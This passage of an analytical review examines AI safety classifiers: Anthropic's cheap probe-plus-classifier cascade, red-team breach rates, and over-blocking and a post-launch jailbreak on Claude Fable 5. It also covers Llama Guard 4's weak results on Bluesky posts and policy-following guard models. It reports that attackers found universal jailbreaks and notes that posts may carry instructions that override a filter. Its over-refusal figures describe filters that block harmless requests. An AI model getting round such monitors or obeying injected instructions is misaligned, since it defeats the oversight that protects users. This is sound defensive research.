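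The researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to break but took 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on every exchange. The table compares the four designs they tested with paid attackers. A serious breach is an attack that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

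| Design | Cost, older design = 100 | Serious breaches | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two tuned classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a tuned classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third design, a small tuned classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger tuned classifier, which makes the decision. The first stage can have a low threshold for flagging exchanges because a false alarm there uses only a little more computing time and doesn't cause a refusal. OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages.

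The cost is easy to work out. If checking an exchange with the larger classifier costs 1, the smaller one costs c, and the first stage passes on a share f of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is c + f. Here the smaller classifier costs about a third as much, and about 10% of exchanges go on to the second stage:

1/3 + 0.10 = 0.433

The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The total is 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything, a 2.3-fold saving. The published saving over the exchange classifier is larger, at 5.4-fold, mainly because the team also replaced the large classifier with a newer one that uses less compute. By their figures, that change alone gives a threefold saving. Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives nearly 7 rather than 5.4, so the rounded figures don't fit together exactly.

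Even if the first stage passed nothing on, this design could not cut compute by more than two thirds. To save much more, the team needed a first stage that used almost no compute.

They found one in the chatbot's own calculations. While a language model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small formula that turns these numbers into a score, in the same way as the scoring layer of a tuned classifier:

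zₜ = W · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, and W and b are the probe's trained weights. A tuned classifier is a separate model that must process the whole conversation again, while the probe uses activations the chatbot has already computed. For a chatbot with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. Training the probe doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it can't damage the chatbot's skills.

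Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the usual training. They average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They also weight the loss at each token by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. The reason is that a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless sentence. The ordinary loss pushes the score for that sentence towards 0.5, because half of the answers that begin this way have the label "harmful". With the new weights and τ = 1, a token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm later in a harmless answer remains expensive. Each change reduced the number of successful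 attacks, and the two together reduced it most.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful answers, slightly more than a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless science questions more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone, and better than combining two fine-tuned classifiers, because the probe and the fine-tuned classifier tend to make different mistakes.

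In the final design, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the tuned Haiku classifier. The decision uses both scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The same cost sum applies, with c close to zero, so the average cost is about 0.055. That is 7.9 times less than 0.433, in line with the roughly eightfold saving the paper reports. Anthropic has since used this design for cybersecurity on Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

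From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real traffic without blocking anything. The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million, including both correct flags and false alarms. Real attempts to get weapons information are probably very rare. If they made up one query in 100,000 and the system caught all of them, only 10 of the 500 flags would be correct, a precision of 2%. False alarms would still affect only about one query in 2,000.

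The new design refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the older two-classifier design when trained on rules of the same scope. This comparison, from Cunningham and colleagues' own table, is fairer than their comparison with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The new design also refused slightly more than the two designs in between. Much of the fall since 2025 must have come from stricter calibration of the older design, because the team now set thresholds so that a classifier flagged only 0.1% of a public collection of chats, while the 2025 limits were several times looser.

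The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the older filter's compute, while the 23.7% from 2025 is a percentage of the chatbot's compute, so the two can't be compared directly. If the older filter still added about 24% to the chatbot's compute, the new one would add less than 1%.

The evidence that the final design is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. At the older design's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 breaches on average, with a roughly 12% chance of one or none by luck. Between campaigns, the researchers also replaced half the test questions and changed the rewards. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

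### False alarms on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers that detect cybersecurity risks, biology and chemistry requests, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said this was no longer enough, because the new model could help with real laboratory research and well-resourced groups might misuse it. To release the model quickly, the company deliberately had the classifiers catch most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones.

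The system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, and told the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the older model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous tasks. Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive because the user still gets a fairly good answer, so a lower threshold is easier to accept. For developers using the programming interface, however, a flag led to an outright refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*.

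Anthropic at first applied safeguards to some other kinds of request without telling users. It apologized within days and made the safeguards visible. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation, which describes a trade-off for any filter. People can probe a visible filter for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time to get right. A hidden filter can target requests more narrowly and so raise fewer false alarms, but users can't tell why their answers have changed.

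Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The table sets this beside the earlier figures.

| Filter | Rules cover | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of 2025 | Four kinds of weapon | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 44% |
| Improved version, wide rules | Four kinds of weapon | Claude.ai traffic refused | About 1.74% |
| Improved version, narrow rules | Chemical weapons | Additional refusals in 5,000 conversations | 0.38 points |
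| Probe and classifier, 2026 | Four kinds of weapon | Queries flagged in shadow mode | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at launch | Cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, copying | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |

The first two rows are reasonably comparable, because both count refused traffic under rules of the same scope. The last row isn't comparable with the others, because it counts sessions, which can contain many queries and are counted if even one is flagged. If a filter flagged 0.05% of queries at random, about 4.9% of sessions with 100 queries would contain a flag. Fable 5 was built for long tasks, so some of the apparent hundredfold difference comes from counting sessions. The rules for Fable 5 were also far broader, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

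An average over all sessions also hides differences between users. A programmer might never see a false alarm, while a biology student would have seen them constantly. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of economically useful work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had interrupted some users' sessions mid-task.

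The wide rules did not prevent every jailbreak. Before the launch, a paid programme of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Soon after the launch, a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned on 1 July with an additional classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure concerns one known technique and can't be compared with the 95% from 2025, which covered many unfamiliar ones.

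On 7 August Anthropic loosened the biology filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same steps as the original method. The team rewrote the constitution to set out in detail which harmless uses are permitted, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. After the change, questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology mostly got through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5.

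Most of the original false alarms therefore occurred because the classifier had learned overly broad rules and applied them correctly. A more accurate model trained on the same rules would have blocked the same questions about symptoms, so the rules had to be changed first. The correction took "several weeks".

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said that all biology-related fallbacks fell by 85%. If that is right, and if traffic stayed similar, at least 85% of the launch version's biology flags were on material the company now considers acceptable, so that version's precision under the new rules was at most 15%. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, said that the filter fires 85% less often on harmless elementary biology and medical questions. Precision can't be calculated from this narrower figure, because it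 leaves out every flag on advanced or dangerous requests. Neither figure measures recall, and the August announcement says only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The cybersecurity figures have a similar problem. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5. Part of that drop comes from a policy change, since the new version is allowed to look for weaknesses in software and the old one wasn't. The 60% therefore doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

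Anthropic's documents use the term "false positive" differently. As a safety margin, the company deliberately has its filters block requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones. The August post counts these blocked requests as false positives. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Fable 5.1, excludes them because it uses the term only for requests that the classifier isn't intended to block. By that definition, a company could reduce its false positives by widening the margin, without letting any more requests through. The *System Card* does report that the cybersecurity filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

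Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, keeps strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations that do biomedical or security work can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which gives approved users the same underlying model, through verification programmes that the company had recently expanded. Better training data can teach a classifier to let questions about symptoms through, but it can't solve the problem for professional biologists, because a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may send the same request, and a classifier that sees only the text has to treat them alike.

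## Llama Guard on Bluesky posts, where the tuned filter did worse than its base model

Anthropic can rewrite its constitution and retrain its classifiers within weeks. A team that downloads a guard model gets the developer's rules and can change them only in the prompt, unless it retrains the model. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested how well changing the prompt works by running Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, on ordinary Bluesky posts. It did much worse than Llama 4 Scout, the general model it derives from, and adding Bluesky's rules to its prompt closed only about a third of the gap.

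### A guard model with a built-in list of harms

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. Its taxonomy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. The team took opening messages from an Anthropic data set and had another Llama model answer them. Meta's in-house red team, which usually attacks models to find their weaknesses, then labeled the 13,997 resulting exchanges. Coverage was uneven, with 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and only 89 about self-harm.

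Llama Guard's prompt contains the list of categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. The model writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes for the violated categories. Because the list is in the prompt, developers can replace it with their own. To teach the model to use the list, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples. They removed the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so a model that ignored the list would get these examples wrong.

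Inan and colleagues then tested the model on OpenAI's moderation data, which uses a different taxonomy. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with descriptions and a few examples added. OpenAI's own filter scored 0.856. Llama Guard did almost as well before it was given OpenAI's categories, so the test mostly shows that the two taxonomies overlap, though Inan and colleagues took it as evidence that the model adapts well. The altered training examples taught the model to drop a category, which is easier than learning a new one or moving the boundary of an old one.

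Later versions added languages and images. Llama Guard 4 came out on 29 April 2025, according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, lists 14 categories, 13 of them based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. The categories describe things a chatbot's response might do, such as defame someone, give false information about voting, or offer specialized medical, legal or financial advice. In Meta's tests on chatbot answers, the model caught 69% of violations in English text, with a false-positive rate of 11%, but only 41% of violations in exchanges with a single image. Meta left out comparisons with competitors' models because those models don't follow Meta's policy. The same mismatch arises when someone uses Llama Guard to enforce another organization's rules.

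### Four sets of posts

Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, along with the labels that Bluesky's moderation service had applied. From these they built a benchmark, ModerationBench, with four sets of about 1,000 posts each:

- Random posts are a sample of everything that users published.
- Moderated posts are ones that Bluesky had labelled, in equal numbers for nine labels such as "porn", "nudity", "graphic-media", "rude" and "threat".
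- Near-moderated posts resemble the moderated ones closely, but Bluesky had not labelled them.
- Safe posts come from the verified accounts of news organizations, universities, governments and similar bodies.

Two of the researchers judged each post separately, and a third settled most of their disagreements. "Unsafe" here means that a post needs one of Bluesky's labels, though Bluesky allows some of these posts if they are labeled, such as consensual pornography. The researchers judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the moderated ones, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of the safe ones.

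They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, which is high. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. They disagreed on 314 of 3,988 posts, so p_o is 0.921. About 30% of all posts are unsafe, so p_e is about 0.578, which gives the published kappa of 0.813. But this figure pools all four sets. On the random posts alone, the annotators disagreed 31 times, and only 27 posts were finally labeled unsafe. Because nearly every post in that set is harmless, chance agreement is very high, and kappa was at most about 0.62. The labels are therefore least reliable on the set that best represents ordinary traffic.

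### Results on random posts

The published percentages are consistent with 988 random posts, 24 of them unsafe. The other 12 posts in the sample of 1,000 were probably videos, since the tests covered only text and images and the dataset card, *ModerationBench* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), mentions video posts. The counts in the table are calculated from those percentages. Shieldstral is a guard model that the French company Mistral tuned to follow whatever policy a customer supplies. Every model had Bluesky's policy in its prompt except Llama Guard in the second-to-last row.

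| Filter | Correctly flagged, of 24 | Wrongly flagged, of 964 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 16 | 13 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 16 | 22 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, prompted | 15 | 19 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout, prompted | 20 | 46 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 14 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
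| Mistral Small 3.2, prompted | 21 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 12 | 62 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 10 | 104 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Shieldstral | 23 | 315 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Llama Guard and Shieldstral have similar F1 scores for opposite reasons. Shieldstral caught all but one of the unsafe posts, but it flagged 338 posts (34%). A moderator reviewing its flags would read about 15 posts for each real violation, compared with about three for Scout. Llama Guard raised fewer false alarms than Shieldstral but missed more than half of the violations. Putting Bluesky's policy in Llama Guard's prompt mostly reduced its false alarms, by 42, and helped it catch two more violations.

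Bluesky's own system made no false alarms but missed 21 of the 24 violations. Its automated part runs a commercial image classifier with high thresholds, such as a score of at least 0.96 for the self-harm label. Human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats. The system's low score partly reflects how the researchers, none of them professional moderators, read Bluesky's policy. They used the same label definitions that the prompted models received, which may favour those models.

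The researchers assembled Bluesky's policy in three parts: short definitions of the labels, the community guidelines, and detailed rules about what each label covers. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the prompted models flagged and raised their F1 by up to 25%.

Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the written policy with past decisions, using ten posts for each label. When the examples were typical of their label, Gemini scored 0.59, about the same as with the written policy. But when they chose the examples most similar to the post under review, the false-positive rate across ten models rose from 13.6% to 28.7%. On Reddit, precedents similar to the post had improved a model's decisions. The results may differ because the harmless Bluesky examples all came from organizations' accounts. A casual post with some swearing probably looked more like the moderated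 examples than like a university's announcement.

### Results on the other three sets

The last row of the next table shows what a filter would score if it flagged every post.

| Filter | Moderated: recall | Moderated: F1 | Near-moderated: recall | Near-moderated: F1 | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own taxonomy | 53% | 0.67 | 47% | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 61% | 0.73 | 52% | 0.58 | 4.5% |
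| Llama 4 Scout | 96% | 0.92 | 93% | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | 97% | 0.91 | 96% | 0.67 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 0.91 | 95% | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.51 | 100% |

A filter that flags every post would score 0.91 on the moderated posts, so the 0.92 scored by Gemini, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-5.6 means little. The near-moderated posts separate the filters better. Gemini scored 0.83 and Gemma 0.81, while Llama Guard with its own taxonomy barely beat flagging everything. Bluesky's system scored zero on this set, but only because the researchers chose posts it hadn't labelled.

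Llama Guard's false-positive rate was higher on the safe posts (15.3%) than on random posts (10.8%), even though the safe posts came from the accounts least likely to break any rules. The paper doesn't break these errors down by category, but the taxonomy may explain them, since health agencies give medical advice and news organizations write about crimes and elections. Replacing the taxonomy with Bluesky's policy cut the rate to 4.5%, as one would expect if many of the false alarms came from categories that Bluesky doesn't have.

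### Why a new list in the prompt wasn't enough

Llama Guard 4's taxonomy has no close equivalent to Bluesky's labels for rude posts, non-sexual nudity and graphic images. It covers hatred based on characteristics such as race or religion, but not plain insults, and it covers erotica, but not artistic nudes. Bluesky had applied each of the nine labels to about a ninth of the moderated posts, so a filter that missed these three would miss about a third of them. Llama Guard could therefore apply its own taxonomy perfectly and still score poorly, because the score partly measures how much Meta's rules differ from Bluesky's.

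Running Llama Guard with Bluesky's policy is a fairer test, but it still called many insults and nude images safe, while Scout flagged them under the same policy. A likely reason is that the labels on Llama Guard's tuning examples all came from roughly the same taxonomy. A model can get such examples right by learning what Meta considers unsafe, without learning to apply a written description of a category. When the description changes, the model is still influenced by the boundaries it learned in tuning, even where they conflict with the new description.

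This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a guard model with a fixed taxonomy for a different purpose. Meta's developer documentation, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, explains how to replace the categories in the prompt. The model still answers in the correct format after the change, so a developer could easily assume that it was applying the new policy. The developer would discover the mistake only by testing the model on posts labelled under that policy.

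### Whether fine-tuning caused the loss

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that tuning a model to a fixed taxonomy limits how far a prompt can steer it. The comparison with Scout has several weaknesses as evidence for this.

The random set contains only 24 unsafe posts, so its recall estimates are imprecise. Llama Guard caught 12 of them with Bluesky's policy, which is compatible with a true recall of 31% to 69%. Scout caught 20, which is compatible with 64% to 93%, so the ranges overlap slightly. But the near-moderated set contains about 340 unsafe posts, and there Scout caught 93% and Llama Guard 52%, so the difference in recall isn't due to chance.

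With the same policy, Llama Guard caught fewer violations than Scout and raised more false alarms. A different threshold would have improved only one of these, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the worse performance either.

The difference in the models' size is a more serious problem. Scout has 109 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them for any one token, according to Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion. Each of Scout's expert layers has one shared block that processes every token, 16 specialized blocks, and a small router that chooses among the specialized blocks. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by deleting the router and all 16 specialized blocks, then tuning what remained without any further general training. The deletion removed nearly nine tenths of the weights before the safety tuning began, and it may have removed some of the knowledge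 needed to recognize an insult or a joke.

The comparison used Scout Instruct, which Meta had also trained to follow instructions of all kinds. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from the version of Scout before that training. The two models therefore share a base model, and Scout Instruct's advantage may come from training that Llama Guard 4 never had.

Llama Guard may also have done worse because Bluesky posts differ from the text it was tuned to judge. In 2023, Inan and colleagues explained that social media filters work badly on chatbots because social posts differ from chatbot text in style and length, and because chatbot filters have to handle a wider range of harms. The same differences can hurt a chatbot filter on social media. Llama Guard is designed for conversations between a user and an agent. A random sample of Bluesky posts can include images without text, text in languages other than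 English, and AI-generated images, and Meta says Llama Guard isn't meant for any of these. Scout's training data included public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Llama Guard started from the same general training but was then tuned for chatbot safety.

The two models may not have had the same instructions either. According to the paper's appendix, Llama Guard got the label definitions and detailed rules but not the community guidelines. Scout appears to have had all three parts, and its F1 improved markedly when it got the full text.

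The comparison for Shieldstral is weaker still. Majumdar and colleagues call the Mistral model in their table its base, but the only general-purpose Mistral model they list without step-by-step reasoning has 24 billion weights. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (*Shieldstral*, 2026) built the filter from Ministral-3B, which has 3 billion. When they tested that model without safety tuning, on data from their own taxonomy, it never flagged anything, so tuning clearly improved it. Inan and colleagues similarly found that Llama 2 couldn't produce a verdict in the right format without tuning.

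Shieldstral also had a different task from the Mistral model, which chose a single label for each post. Shieldstral answered ten yes-or-no questions, one for each harm label, and the researchers flagged the post if any score reached 0.5. Ten questions give a filter ten chances to raise a false alarm. If its errors on the questions were independent, a false-positive rate of only 3.9% per question would produce the 32.7% that it showed on random posts:

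1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰ ≈ 0.33

In practice the errors probably overlap, so the rate per question would be higher. But Shieldstral had slightly better recall than the Mistral model, and a higher threshold might have removed many of its false alarms with little loss of recall. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures, which cover only one threshold.

Many of Llama Guard's misses were in categories that its taxonomy leaves out, which supports blaming the taxonomy. If the model were simply too small, it should do worse in every category. Its trouble with images could explain the missed nudity and gore, but not the missed insults, which are mostly text. Tuning to a fixed taxonomy therefore probably accounts for part of the gap between Llama Guard and Scout, but how large a part is unknown. A platform choosing between these two models doesn't need to know the cause, since Scout did better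 regardless.

### An experiment that could isolate the effect

A clean test would start from one model and change only the tuning. Researchers could leave one copy of Scout Instruct unchanged, then use LoRA to tune a second copy on chatbot exchanges labelled under Llama Guard's taxonomy and a third on the same number of Bluesky posts labelled under Bluesky's policy. They would then give every copy the same policy text, require the same output format, and use a separate batch of posts to set each copy's threshold.

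If the copy tuned on chatbot exchanges did worse on Bluesky posts than the untuned copy, the tuning would be the cause, since both copies would have the same size and general training. The copy tuned on Bluesky posts would show whether the harm comes from tuning itself or from tuning on the wrong material. The wrong material is more likely, because tuning on each community's own decisions helped in the Reddit results. To separate the effect of the taxonomy from that of the chatbot material, the researchers would need one more copy, tuned on the same exchanges but under many different policies.

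They should also repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can give different results. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), which compares ways of building guard models, uses one set of training data, tests some of the variants on the same base model, and reports the average and spread of three runs for each. A separate result for English posts without images would show how much of the loss comes from formats that Llama Guard doesn't support. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* used only such posts, so collecting a sample of them is practical.

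The test would also need many more unsafe posts, because measuring recall to within about seven percentage points takes roughly 200. At the rate of unsafe posts in ModerationBench, researchers would have to label more than 8,000 random posts to find that many.

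## Filters tuned to follow whatever policy they are given

Llama Guard's training tied it to one taxonomy. To avoid this, some developers tune filters on many policies that give different verdicts on similar text. Such a filter takes a policy as input every time it runs, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. Three open models of this kind, CoPE, gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral, do well in their developers' own tests. But a classifier trained for one policy beat gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral by more than ten points of F1 when its developers tested both models on that policy.

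### How contradictory examples force a model to use the policy

Suppose two forums have policies that differ in one clause. Forum A removes posts that call for excluding people because of their religion, nationality or occupation. Forum B's policy is the same, except that it leaves out occupation. These are the correct verdicts on two posts:

| Post | Forum A | Forum B |
|---|---|---|
| "Lawyers should be banned from this town." | Remove | Keep |
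| "Foreigners should be banned from this town." | Remove | Remove |

Each training example consists of a policy, a post and the verdict. A model that ignores the policy has to give the post about lawyers the same probability of removal, p, in both examples, although the labels are opposite. Its average cross-entropy loss on the pair is

−½ [log p + log(1 − p)]

If a model ignores the policy, no amount of training can bring its loss below 0.69, the value at p = 0.5. A model that uses the policy can give the post a probability of 0.99 under A and 0.01 under B, which cuts the loss to 0.01.

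The post about foreigners is also necessary, because without it a model could get every example right by removing everything under A's policy and nothing under B's. With both posts, the model has to connect the word "lawyers" with the clause about occupation.

The policies also have to disagree often. If three quarters of the training policies called for removing the post about lawyers, a model that ignored the policy could output p = 0.75 and always remove the post. It would be right three times out of four, so using the policy would improve its accuracy less than if the policies were evenly split.

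Many models fail this kind of test. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a benchmark in which models judge the same image under two policies. In the paper's examples, several models recognized the risky content but gave the same verdict under both policies.

### CoPE

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to whole policies in *CoPE*, using LoRA to tune Google's Gemma 2 9B. Samidh Chakrabarti and Dave Willner, both formerly at Facebook, founded the start-up Zentropi, which released the model in July 2025.

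The team wrote a moderate policy for each of seven areas: hate speech, sexual content, violent threats, harassment, self-harm, drug sales and toxicity. For each area they added four versions, ranging from very permissive to very strict. In some areas they also made three to five small variants of each of the five policies, for example by dropping one protected group and changing nothing else. Each of those areas then had 15 to 25 policies, all applied to the same texts.

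The method works only if the policy's wording determines how each text should be labelled. A post about landlords would be a bad example for the two forums, because people can disagree about whether being a landlord is an occupation, and the model would have to guess. To find such ambiguities, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus reword each policy without changing its meaning. They then labelled the same texts under both wordings with SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4. Where the labels differed, people checked the texts and the researchers revised the policy. They repeated this until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

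This procedure measures whether one AI tool gives consistent labels under both wordings of a policy, although Chakrabarti and colleagues describe their standard as agreement between human readers. If SafetyKit misapplied the policy in the same way both times, nobody would have checked the label.

CoPE outputs a single token, 0 or 1, and takes less than 200 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics card. The table shows F1 scores on texts and policy variants that the team kept out of training. Ethos is a public hate-speech data set from other researchers. ShieldGemma is Google's guard model with a fixed taxonomy, and the team left it out for areas its taxonomy didn't cover.

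| Test set | CoPE | GPT-4o, prompted | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.75 | – |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

The comparison with ShieldGemma is more informative than the one between Llama Guard and Scout, because ShieldGemma is the same size as CoPE and was tuned from the same family of models. CoPE's lead is large on the team's own test sets, but the labels there came from the same procedure as CoPE's training labels. The lead shrinks to two points on Ethos. The test policies were also variants of the same seven starting policies, so the scores don't show how CoPE would handle a new subject, such as cheating in video games.

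The researchers tested CoPE only on English text. They avoided policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, and they haven't checked the model systematically for bias against particular groups. CoPE gives no reasons for its verdicts. A newer version, Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, uses a larger Gemma 4 model and accepts up to 256,000 tokens, enough for very long policies.

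Willner's main argument for such models is that a team can test a change to a policy's wording on real posts immediately, without waiting months to retrain a classifier or moderators. Bernard (2025), in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*, quotes him comparing the usual way of writing policies to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel".

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. It reads a policy and a text, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. OpenAI fine-tuned both versions from its open gpt-oss models and has said little about the training data. But OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool behind the approach. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model labels content under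 a policy and gets a reward when its verdict matches that of human experts.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares each model with its base model. In OpenAI's internal test, a model gets several policies at once and scores a point only if its verdict is correct under all of them.

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
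|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (base) | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base) | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |

The first column looks low because the scoring is strict. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were ten and the errors were independent, a score of 46% would mean about 93% accuracy on each policy, and the base model's 32.5% would mean about 89%.

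These figures are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model better at following policies, since the model's size and general training are the same before and after. Llama Guard's poor results on Bluesky therefore don't show that safety tuning in general makes a model harder to steer.

Tuning made the smaller model worse at resisting user messages that tried to override the system's instructions. It kept to the system's instructions in 51% of these tests, down from 64% before tuning. OpenAI ran the tests in ordinary chat, not in classification, but the weakness could matter for a filter because the author of a post can include instructions to the filter. On exam questions in 14 languages, the tuned models did about as well as their base models.

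Speed is the main practical limit. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of a product's total computing power for safety reasoning. In areas such as biology and self-harm, it first runs small, high-recall classifiers and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. Anthropic's two-stage design saves computation in the same way.

### Shieldstral

Mistral's Shieldstral has only 3 billion weights and doesn't write out any reasoning. It receives a general instruction, a text or image, and one question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" It computes a score from its raw values for "yes" and "no", with the formula that Wang and Li use for "safe" and "unsafe". According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

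*Shieldstral* describes 54.1 million training samples. The team made about 45.2 million of them by converting texts from public data sets into yes-or-no questions, and 4.5 million involve images. The same harmful text appears both with a question about the harm it contains, labelled "yes", and with a question about a different harm, labelled "no".

The other 4.4 million samples teach finer distinctions. A language model took a harmless text and rewrote it to fit one category of harm but not a neighbouring one. It might describe an assault but no kidnapping, for instance. The team then paired the rewritten text with a question about each. These generated samples made a large difference on a validation set of unfamiliar categories:

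| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tuned on public data | 90.8% | 46.0% | 0.611 |
| Tuned on public and generated data | 75.9% | 95.0% | 0.844 |
| Merged model | 92.0% | 85.7% | 0.887 |

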